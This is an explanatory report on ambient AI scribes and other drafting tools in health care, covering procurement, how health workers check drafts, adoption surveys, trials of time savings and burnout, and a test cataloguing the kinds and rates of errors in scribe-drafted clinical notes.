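# AI tools that frontline health workers did not choose and cannot verify

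## Who buys the tools, who uses them and how they produce a note

Hospitals, clinics and insurers are buying AI tools that write text for health workers to approve. The best known is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The National Health Service (NHS) in Britain calls it ambient voice technology, or AVT. Back-office tools draft replies to patients' messages, suggest billing codes or prepare requests for an insurer's authorization. A worker's sign-off turns the draft into an official record or message and makes that worker answerable for its contents. In many workplaces, the person who signs did not choose the tool and does not know how often its drafts are wrong.

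In November 2025, Jeannine Urban went for a checkup at a Penn Internal Medicine practice in Media, Pennsylvania. Her physician did not type during the exam because an ambient scribe was taking the notes, according to *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026). At the end of the 30-minute visit, the physician showed Urban the summary, so both of them could compare it with what they remembered.

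Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in Oakland, California, has been less happy with a scribe that an employer chose. Boyer works for Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, which rolled out software from Abridge. In KFF Health News' *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*, Boyer calls it "not super useful". Boyer and colleagues end up correcting the drafts.

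### Who decides, who checks and who bears the errors

The decision to buy a scribe is usually made outside the consulting room. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the vendor Ambience Healthcare, describe how the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, introduced its scribe in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. After a pilot, an executive sponsor group oversaw the rollout and a project council ran it. Separate groups handled IT, training, product feedback, and billing and collection, and another reviewed utilization and promoted adoption. Clinician leaders took part, and an advisory group gathered clinicians' comments on content and formatting. The contract set milestones for the number of clinicians onboarded. The paper also mentions standards for note quality but gives no figure for accuracy.

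In England, individual NHS organisations buy the tools, and NHS England keeps a national registry of suppliers. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, suppliers declare that they meet the requirements, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the paperwork is complete and does not endorse any supplier. The guidance is addressed to the chief information officers of the organisations that buy the tools, who must ensure that users review and approve every output.

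The AI tools that reach a ward also depend on which electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, orders and results, the hospital has already chosen. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 American Hospital Association survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied solely on their health record supplier's tool. Hospitals with records from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than hospitals with other suppliers.

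The clinician who held the consultation has to check the draft, because they can compare it with what they remember and their name goes on it. In June 2025, NHS England wrote to general practitioners (GPs, the British family doctors), telling them to stop using scribes that did not comply with NHS standards. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHS England reiterated in the letter that liability sits with the individual user or the practice.

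Nurses and coders are further removed from the consultation. Richwine and colleagues found that a third of US hospitals use AI to summarise charts for nursing handoff. A nurse who reads such a summary at the start of a shift did not witness the events it describes. A coder, who turns the record into the codes that payment depends on, works from the signed note and never heard the consultation, so an error that the clinician missed looks like any other sentence. In the 45% of hospitals where AI also suggests codes, the coder may be comparing one tool's output with another's.

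Patients have the least say and the most to lose, since a wrong or missing line can change a diagnosis or a treatment. They can refuse the recording, but whether they do depends a good deal on how staff ask. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research in which 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some clinicians do not ask at all. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, told reporters for The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that at an appointment Pacheco attended as a patient, the doctor announced that the scribe would be on. Pacheco refused, sensed the doctor's discomfort, and later changed doctors.

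### From speech to signed note

The process is fairly standard across products. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript with speaker labels, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews the draft, and the approved text goes into the health record. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, for example, switched on a Microsoft scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rollout went.

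**Audio capture.** The Vanderbilt clinician asks for the patient's consent, opens the health record's app on an iPhone or iPad and starts recording. The clinician knows the recording is running but can less easily tell what happens to the sound. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether a product reduces background noise, filters out frequencies or cuts long silences and passages it classes as irrelevant. A clinician can discover such a cut only by noticing later that its content is missing.

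**Speech recognition.** Software converts the sound into words. Engineers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which compares the output with a correct reference transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

O'Kane and colleagues put the word error rate of professional human transcribers at around 6%. That would be 120 errors in a 2,000-word consultation, most of them harmless. But the measure weights every word equally, so a missing "not" counts no more than a missing "well". The clinician does not see the error rate and may not see the transcript.

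The software labels each stretch of speech with its speaker, a step called diarisation. This matters most when a relative or an interpreter is in the room. If a daughter describes her own back pain and the software labels her words as the patient's, the note can wrongly record that the patient has back pain. Some products let the user read the transcript, correct words and move a line to the right speaker. NHS England lists all of these features as questions for the supplier, which suggests that buyers should not assume a product has them.

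A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, condenses the transcript into a draft note. Some products also give it material from the existing health record. A template supplies the headings. At Vanderbilt, clinicians received the text within minutes in up to four parts: history of the present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan. They could change the style, for instance to bullet points.

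Transcription aims to record what people said accurately, whereas writing a note requires someone to judge what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. NHS England distinguishes "extractive" summaries, which lift content directly from the transcript, from "abstractive" ones, which combine information into new sentences. Abstracted sentences are harder to trace to a source than extracted ones because they may draw on several passages, or on none. The clinician sees the finished note but not what the model left out, or why.

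The clinician edits the draft and signs it. Scribes that connect to the health record then write the text into it, but in one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues describe, most products still relied on copy and paste. NHS England calls integration essential, partly because pasting can put a note in the wrong patient's record. The same recording can also produce a referral letter, a letter to the patient and a set of clinical codes, so one misheard word can end up in several documents. Whether the user can review the codes and control what passes into other systems depends on the product.

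Retention periods for audio and transcripts vary by product. Kaiser told The Markup that it keeps recordings for at most 14 days, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients, especially in psychotherapy, but after two weeks nobody at Kaiser can check a doubtful sentence against the recording.

### Three meanings of "verify"

When employers tell staff to verify the output, they normally mean checking an individual draft against what was said. "Verify" can also mean knowing the tool's error rate or testing the vendor's claims. A worker acting alone can only check drafts, and can do so only imperfectly.

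To check a draft, the clinician needs enough time to read it and either a good memory of the consultation or the transcript. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page shows that something important from the consultation is missing. The check is more reliable straight after the visit than at the end of a day of twenty patients.

To measure a scribe's error rate, someone has to sample many consultations, keep the recordings, establish what each note should contain and count the departures. A clinician's own experience is not enough, because it covers few notes and includes only the errors that the clinician noticed. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a person who reads *n* drafts flawlessly and finds no serious error can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. After 100 clean drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about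 one serious error in every 33 drafts. Published figures for other products help little, because scribes differ widely. In the research that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, different scribes agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same encounter.

Buyers have the access needed to test a vendor's claims, but workers do not. A therapist or ward nurse, for example, cannot demand a supplier's safety file. NHS England tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, including validation by prospective users, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Validation here means that someone other than the vendor tests the tool's accuracy on cases like the buyer's own.

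Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in Oakland and a member of a union bargaining committee, asked Kaiser's leadership about privacy protections and safeguards for its AI scribe. Marcucci-Morris told The Markup that the reply amounted to "We vet the technology, therapist. Don't worry." By this account, Kaiser declined to show its evidence. Brian Hoberman, chief information officer of Kaiser's Northern California physician group, has said that Kaiser introduced the scribe "after careful review and diligent testing". Both accounts can be true, but even if Kaiser tested the scribe well, a therapist who has not seen the results has only Kaiser's word for it.

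A California bill would require that health workers receive written notice of how an employer's AI tool works, its limits and its data, according to an April analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The notice could include an error rate, though the summary of the bill does not mention one. Doctors seem to want someone else to test the tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of respondents said it was important for adoption that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

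### How many workers use the tools

Estimates of who uses the tools depend on who is surveyed. Richwine and colleagues count a hospital as a user even if few of its staff have opened the software. The American Medical Association and Doximity, an online network for physicians, asked doctors what they themselves use. Two surveys cover British GPs, one by Derksen and colleagues and the other *Ambient AI in primary care*. For nurses, the main sources are Nurse.org's *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) and McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*.

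| Who answered | When | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | April–October 2025 | 73% use ambient documentation, 45% AI billing codes, 42% AI patient messages, 30% AI prior authorizations | Richwine and colleagues |
| US physicians | January–February 2026 | 28% use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes; 19% for draft replies to patients | American Medical Association |
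| US physicians | January 2026 | 29% use scribes or other voice-based documentation, up from 20% in April 2025 | Doximity |
| UK GPs (1,003) | August 2025 | 14% use a scribe | *Ambient AI in primary care* |
| UK GPs (598) | published May 2026 | 40% use a scribe | Derksen and colleagues |
| US nurses | 2026 | 25% used any AI tool at work in the past 30 days | Nurse.org |
| US nurses | 2026 | more than 75% use AI in daily work, about 10% heavily | McKinsey |

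The share is lower among physicians (28 or 29%) than among hospitals (73%) partly because many physicians work outside hospitals and those with access to a tool don't always use it. At Vanderbilt, about half of the clinicians with access had tried the scribe by the end of March 2025, and it contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that, in a comparison of clinicians at several US health systems, only 32% of scribe users turned it on in more than half of their visits.

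The two British figures are harder to reconcile. Derksen and colleagues surveyed a young and largely male sample in which men were more likely to use scribes, but weighting the results raised the estimate to 43%. Growth in use between the two surveys may explain part of the difference, and recruitment may too, if GPs interested in scribes were more likely to respond.

The surveys of nurses give very different headline figures for AI use, and neither figure isolates tools that draft text. Nurse.org's breakdown by job is more informative. Use is highest in the jobs with the most desk work: 43% of case managers had used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of intensive-care nurses and 8% of nurses in long-term care.

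### How far workers chose them

None of these surveys reports how many workers can choose whether to use a tool, how many feel they should use it and how many must. The only substitute here is examples from individual workplaces, which range from leaving the choice to workers to instructing them to use the tool.

British GPs come closest to choosing their own tools. In a survey by Derksen and colleagues, 63% of the 240 current users gave a colleague's recommendation as a reason for choosing their scribe, and 20% said they had decided independently. Only 26% said their practice had commissioned it, and 13% said a regional NHS body had (respondents could give several reasons). Elsewhere, as in Ontario, family doctors may buy from an official list. However, a colleague's recommendation doesn't come with an error rate, and doctors who chose their tool are no better able to verify it than those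 who didn't. In one study of GPs that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, only 66% had read the terms and conditions.

Some American doctors have also moved ahead of their employers. A survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a physician-founded company, contrasts doctors' own adoption of AI with slow formal rollouts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption*. But in an American Medical Association survey, only 23% of respondents owned all or part of their practice. Of all those surveyed, 55% wanted employers to consult them on adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it.

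Vanderbilt made its scribe optional and did not ask users to see more patients. Of the 209 users who answered a survey, 67% said they would be very disappointed to lose it, but only 22% of those invited replied and the survey left out clinicians who had never tried it. Non-users told the hospital that they were content with how they already worked, had an Android phone or were reluctant to use AI. Some who stopped using it said that editing the draft took longer than writing the note. Others were affected too, since Vanderbilt covered about 40% of the price by ending virtual-scribe contracts and relying less on human scribes in the room. Wright and colleagues also concede that wide availability could raise expectations of efficiency for all clinicians, including those who never use the tool.

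The Cleveland Clinic pushed adoption harder. Merlino and colleagues report no rule that clinicians must use the scribe, but department chairs had dashboards showing their staff's training and onboarding, along with ready-made messages to send them. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended training and 4,826 used the scribe at least once. After a year, clinicians who had used it at least 50 times turned it on in 70% of eligible encounters. The first wave of the rollout consisted of clinicians who had tested other companies' scribes in the pilot and now moved to the one the clinic had selected, so joining the pilot did not necessarily mean choosing that scribe. Pilots are also an imperfect guide to what other clinicians want because, as Leung (2025) points out in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, they often draw on volunteers who may already favour the technology.

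Whether Kaiser's clinicians are free to decline the scribe is in dispute. Marcucci-Morris declined to use it and still works there. But as a union steward, Marcucci-Morris represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, and says that managers in those meetings frequently recommend the scribe as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. "I consider that to be coercive," Marcucci-Morris told The Markup. This is one side's account, from a period of contract bargaining, and many of Kaiser's doctors have adopted the software. Kaiser Permanente counted 7,260 physicians in Northern California who used a scribe between October 2023 and December 2024, of whom 3,447 did so in at least 100 encounters. Mental health physicians were among those more likely to use one. The therapists object partly to being excluded from the decision. Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce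 is met with fear, pushback* (2026) reports that those who went on strike in Northern California want Kaiser to involve them in developing and introducing AI tools.

As far as the surveys can show, nurses have less say than doctors. In Nurse.org's survey, 19% of respondents said nurses have meaningful input into which AI tools their workplace selects and how it uses them, 40% said they do not and 41% were unsure. Of those with some exposure to the tools, 60% said their employer had not trained them adequately. One exception is UCLA Health, where a small group of nurses is testing a chart-summary tool from Epic on realistic patient scenarios and sending the company comments.

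The clearest case of required use comes from back-office work. Twelve nurses at Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx reviewed whether patients needed care and whether insurance would cover it. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that when they returned from a strike in February 2026, they had to start using Datavant, software that speeds up sending patient information to insurers. Montefiore later laid off 12 nurses from that department. OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records the New York State Nurses Association's claim that the hospital broke union contracts by replacing the nurses with AI. It also includes the hospital's reply that it uses the software for nonclinical paperwork.

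## What ambient scribes have done to working time

Hospitals buy ambient scribes mainly to cut the time clinicians spend on notes, and most of the research has measured that time. In the best studies, scribes do save time, but only about a minute per visit or less. Clinicians who use them also tend to report less exhaustion and better contact with patients, and these gains seem larger than the time saved would suggest. Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinicians who wanted to try the tool.

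### The randomized trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA Health in California to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or work as usual as a control group. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and its main outcome was the time each physician spent writing a note, taken from computer logs.

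Physicians with Nabla cut their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds of the time saved per note. Lukac and colleagues put the relative reduction at 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. For DAX the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

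Physicians in the two scribe groups turned the scribe on in about 15,000 of their 48,349 visits, or only about a third. The averages include the visits without it, so the time saved when a physician does use the scribe may be larger. Physicians may also have picked the visits where they expected it to help.

A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin, with well-being as its primary outcome, gave 66 clinicians a scribe from Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the controls. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about trial methods, reports average reductions of 21 minutes in time spent on notes and 30 minutes in work outside working hours. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), a presentation of the trial, reports that without the most extreme 3% of observations, the after-hours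 saving fell to about 11 minutes per eight-hour workday and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes remained about 20 minutes. These clinicians used the scribe in a median of 71% of notes, far more than those at UCLA.

Two other trials reported different results for evening work. At Providence, a US health system, clinicians with DAX spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, according to TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements*. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 volunteers try two products in random order. One product saved about three more minutes a day on notes than the other, but evening work hardly changed. Every participant used a scribe, so the trial is good evidence on which product is better but weaker evidence on whether either is better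 than no scribe.

### The study of 8,581 clinicians

The largest study is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, which appeared in the medical journal JAMA. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. At four of the five, clinicians opted in. Rotenstein and colleagues compared the change among adopters with the change among everyone else:

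effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Average documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours among clinicians who adopted scribes and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among those who did not, a relative reduction of 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Half of that difference comes from the increase among non-adopters. These raw averages are rough because the "after" period for everyone at an institution begins when its first clinician got a scribe. Adjusting for differences between clinicians, months and numbers of visits gives an estimated reduction of 16.0 minutes.

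Total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes. This saving and the saving on documentation are both per eight hours of scheduled patient time, which may be spread over more than one day if a doctor also teaches or does research. NEJM Clinician restates the saving in total record time as about two minutes per hour of care. If a clinician sees 16 patients in eight hours, the saving on documentation is one minute a visit.

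Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, reports the saving as 16 minutes per encounter. That unit cannot be right, because before they had a scribe, adopters spent about 161 minutes on documentation per eight patient hours, or about ten minutes per visit if they had 16 visits in that time.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more documentation time, 27.3 minutes per eight patient hours. Mass General Brigham's figure that 32% of adopters used it this often comes from this study, and it counts the 452 adopters with no usage data as infrequent users. Among the 1,357 adopters with usage data, 43% were frequent users.

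Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant, though some alternative analyses found a significant drop. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, or about one extra visit every two weeks. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption. Because the study was not randomized, some of the difference may reflect who chose to adopt.

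Smaller studies often find larger time savings. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a University of Pennsylvania study by Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), which found 20.4% less time in notes per appointment and 30% less after-hours work. The largest reductions come from simulations. In a Canadian simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation time fell by 69.1%, but the encounters did not get significantly shorter.

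### What the NHS claims

When NHS England announced the registry of suppliers in January 2026, it said that scribes could save clinicians "up to 2 or 3 minutes" per consultation but gave no source for the figure (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026).

The same announcement describes a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. NHS England sponsored the study, and Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit led it. Appointments were 8.2% shorter with a scribe, which is 49 seconds off a ten-minute appointment. To save two minutes, an appointment would have to last about 24 minutes. Clinicians might save more time after the patient leaves, but the announcement has no figure for that. Its claim that scribes let clinicians spend nearly a quarter more time with patients refers to a 23.5% rise in direct interaction during appointments, so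 the extra time comes from looking at the screen less.

Few studies have timed clinicians' work directly. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) put observers in consulting rooms at Singapore General Hospital. Nine experienced users of the hospital's own scribe each worked one clinic session with it and one without. Over 169 consultations, documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without. The 4.5 minutes includes reviewing and editing the draft and copying it into the record. Total time per patient did not change significantly.

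| Source | Saving per visit or note | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | about 23 seconds | randomized trial, computer logs |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | not significant | same trial |
| Tan and colleagues | about 48 seconds | observers timing nine experienced users |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | about 1 minute, assuming 16 visits in eight hours | adopters compared with non-adopters |
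| NHS England | up to 2 or 3 minutes | no source given |

Some clinicians may achieve the NHS figure, as its "up to" wording allows. But it looks two to three times too high, or more, as a planning assumption for an average consultation.

### Less exhaustion, more eye contact

The evidence that scribes improve well-being is stronger than the evidence that they save time. At UCLA, burnout scores were about 7% better in both scribe groups than in the control group. DAX users improved as much as Nabla users even though DAX saved them no measurable time, so time savings can't fully explain the improvement. Doctors may be less tired when they don't have to remember everything for a note, even if finishing it takes just as long. The physicians also knew which group they were in, and people who get a tool they hoped for may rate their work more favorably.

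The Wisconsin trial found a 20% reduction in burnout, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away.

The best-known burnout figure comes from weaker evidence. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson, Meeker and colleagues report that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days among 263 clinicians at six US health systems. The study had no control group. It also began with 451 volunteers, and if those who disliked the scribe were less likely to finish, the result overstates the fall in burnout.

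Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the studies that used established questionnaires. The odds of burnout roughly halved with a scribe, but only three studies contributed to that estimate, and the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a large fall to a large rise. They rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for lower mental workload and low for burnout. They also note that the evidence comes only from voluntary early adopters. It therefore doesn't show how a scribe affects the workload of a therapist whose manager recommends one during a disciplinary meeting.

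Patients seem to benefit too. In Singapore, clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe, up from 70%, and 27 of 39 patients surveyed agreed that their doctor focused on them more. One British GP told researchers that a scribe "takes away the cognitive burden in your day" and saves about an hour of administration daily, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. That is far more than the average saving in the trials, but it could be true for a GP who sees many patients and used to type long notes.

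### Who gets the saved time

Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) reports that GPs in focus groups said they mostly used the time they saved to rest and to work less overtime. Policymakers had hoped the time would go to more appointments. NHS England says it wants clinicians to use it to "see other patients". At the emergency departments in the London study, patients seen per shift rose by 13.4%.

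The JAMA study does not clearly show that the saved time went to clinicians' evenings. Total record time fell by less than documentation time, so some of the saving went into other work on the computer. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this work was answering patients' messages, dealing with test results or reviewing documentation for accuracy, but they did not measure which. Some of the saved time probably went to extra patients. A clinician with two full clinic days a week would save 32 minutes of documentation a week, and half of an extra 30-minute visit would take 15 of those minutes. None of the five institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

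The financial gains for employers are modest. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate $167 a month in extra visit revenue per adopter. A University of California, San Francisco study of 1,565 physicians found that adopters generated 5.8% more billing units, worth about $3,044 a year per adopter. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from more care or from fuller documentation and coding, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

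A hospital can save more by dropping human scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that at UW Health the number of clinicians using virtual scribes (people who write the notes remotely) fell from 250 to 35. Costs fell by $4.4 million, and the health system cut $2 million from its budget. But replacing a human scribe with an AI one leaves only the clinician to notice mistakes in the note, because a human scribe also follows the visit and might catch them.

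Clinicians could use the time a scribe saves to check its drafts carefully, but whether they do depends on who gets that time. If the employer fills it with patients, each careful check delays the next appointment. If clinicians keep it, they can check properly, but they go home later than if they skipped the check. An employer could instead set some of the time aside for review, but none of the trials describes one that did.

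Scribes are usually judged by how much they reduce documentation time, which includes time spent reviewing drafts. A clinician who signs a draft without reading it therefore appears in the logs as one of the scribe's biggest successes. Even the observers in Singapore did not time review separately from editing and copying. A reported saving of one minute could mean that the scribe removed a minute of typing, that it removed two minutes of typing and added one of checking, or that the clinician barely checked the draft.

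One Massachusetts health system paid virtual scribes to review and finalize notes drafted by AI (I.M. Matters, 2025). The main outcomes in the study of that programme were after-hours work, late notes and financial productivity. They did not include accuracy, although the reviewers were presumably added to improve the notes.

### Why buyers measure minutes and satisfaction

The time clinicians spend on documentation is easy to measure. All five institutions in the JAMA study used Epic, whose database already tracks it. A satisfaction survey takes little more effort. Both measures also bear on problems that executives have to solve, since exhausted doctors leave and are expensive to replace. Scott Smitherman, Providence's chief medical information officer, told TechTarget that it introduced its scribe to address burnout and not "as a productivity thing". Asking clinicians how they feel is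 a reasonable way to test whether the scribe helps with burnout.

Clinician satisfaction is a poor test of whether the notes are right, because a clinician who misses an omission is just as satisfied as one whose draft had none. Measuring accuracy takes far more work, though some buyers attempt it. UW Health had a language model grade nearly 8,000 notes for accuracy and thoroughness, among other things. When UCLA asked its physicians about errors, they said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

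The figures also leave out time that other people lose. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time documenting, but their notes got longer. A clinician may save a minute on a longer note while every nurse, coder and specialist who opens it later spends more time reading. Gong and colleagues found no study that measured the burden of checking with a validated instrument, and Leung points out that effects on patients' health and safety remain largely unexamined.

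### Nurses and allied staff

There is good evidence for one group of non-physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who examine and treat patients themselves. The JAMA study included 198 of them who adopted scribes. They saved 39.3 minutes of record time per eight patient hours, compared with 8.2 for senior physicians, and their after-hours work fell by 19.7 minutes. They also saw almost two more patients a week. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this group got back 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians did at Jefferson, another US health system.

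These results probably don't apply to ward nurses, who record observations and care throughout a shift and seldom have a single consultation to summarise. Leung found few studies of scribes among non-physicians, and the nursing papers in that review were about language models for documentation, not ambient scribes. None of the trials above gives separate results for physiotherapists, social workers or other allied staff, so an employer who promises them a time saving is extrapolating from doctors.

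## What the notes get wrong, and how often

AI scribes' drafts contain errors fairly often. In a test of three commercial scribes published in August 2026, nearly a third of the drafts contained at least one confirmed error, and most of the errors could have affected treatment or safety. Doctors at a Californian health system who rated the drafts of their own notes judged that about one in 20 could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. Published error rates vary enormously, though, and much of the variation comes from how researchers count errors.

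### Kinds of error

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three scribes, labelled A, B and C, and compared the notes with the transcripts. They found examples of most kinds of error.

An omission is important information that was established in the consultation but is missing from the draft. In one case, a clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but Scribe B's note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. Scribe A's note included the advice but not the diagnosis, so the next reader would see a plan without the reason for it.

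A hallucination is something in the draft that nobody said or did. When one patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, the answer was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early for a suspected heart attack, so a colleague who trusted the note could withhold a treatment the patient needed. When another patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, in its place. Either scribe could have marked the information as missing.

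Sometimes the draft covers the right subject but gets a detail wrong. When a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth.

An accidental inclusion is something people really said that does not belong in the note, or that the note attributes to the wrong person. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's scribe in their clinics. The clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the scribe included that discussion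 in the note.

A scribe can also record a treatment that the clinician has just taken back. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribes A and B both recorded the spica as applied. This single consultation doesn't show how often the mistake happens, but related mistakes appeared more widely. One note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to book it, and another listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Clinicians in Irvine similarly complained that when they say "possibly" about a diagnosis, the draft records it as definite.

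Some notes record a physical examination for a telephone call. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet Scribe C's note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Scribes B and C made this kind of mistake in ten consultations between them. It matters because later readers assume a clinician saw whatever is recorded as an examination finding, whereas they know a patient's description may be mistaken.

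### The test of three scribes

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations: 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to American clinics, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C processed replayed audio. Scribe A processed transcripts and generated two versions of each note, so the 142 consultations produced 565 notes.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 check every note for errors 12 times. It flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

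The 618 findings include duplicates, because two searches could turn up the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, though grouping the findings differently gives 352 to 529. The duplicates don't affect the share of notes with an error. Of the 617 findings that received a severity grade, 476 were critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk.

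The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication lists. Another 93 were invented names or sexes, and 53 were diagnoses that the clinician said aloud but the draft left out. All 53 omitted diagnoses came from Scribe A, while the 42 false examination findings came only from Scribes B and C. A clinician who gets used to one scribe's weaknesses may therefore look for the wrong mistakes after the employer switches to another.

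None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally have given them the patient's name and sex. A scribe in a real clinic also has the date of the visit, whereas these scribes sometimes turned "yesterday" into the day before the researchers ran the test. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This adjustment is rough because it assumes that a record would have prevented every error of these two kinds and no others. It also leaves out any new errors that might arise when the record is out of date or contradicts the patient.

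The consultations were staged, and real ones tend to be longer and messier. The traps that the researchers planted in 30 of the scripts they wrote do not seem to have inflated the error rate. Only 18.3% of the notes from those scripts had a verified error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the recorded British consultations.

A more serious limitation is that AI models did nearly all the reviewing. A physician among the researchers checked 21 of the verified findings without knowing their status and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But these two clinicians also upheld all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw, which were drawn from those the AI panel had rated important. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error. With only 33 of the 618 findings checked, it's hard to tell. The researchers work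 at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have some commercial interest in the subject, though they did not test or use any of its products. They keep the three scribes anonymous, so clinicians can't look up the one their workplace uses.

### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

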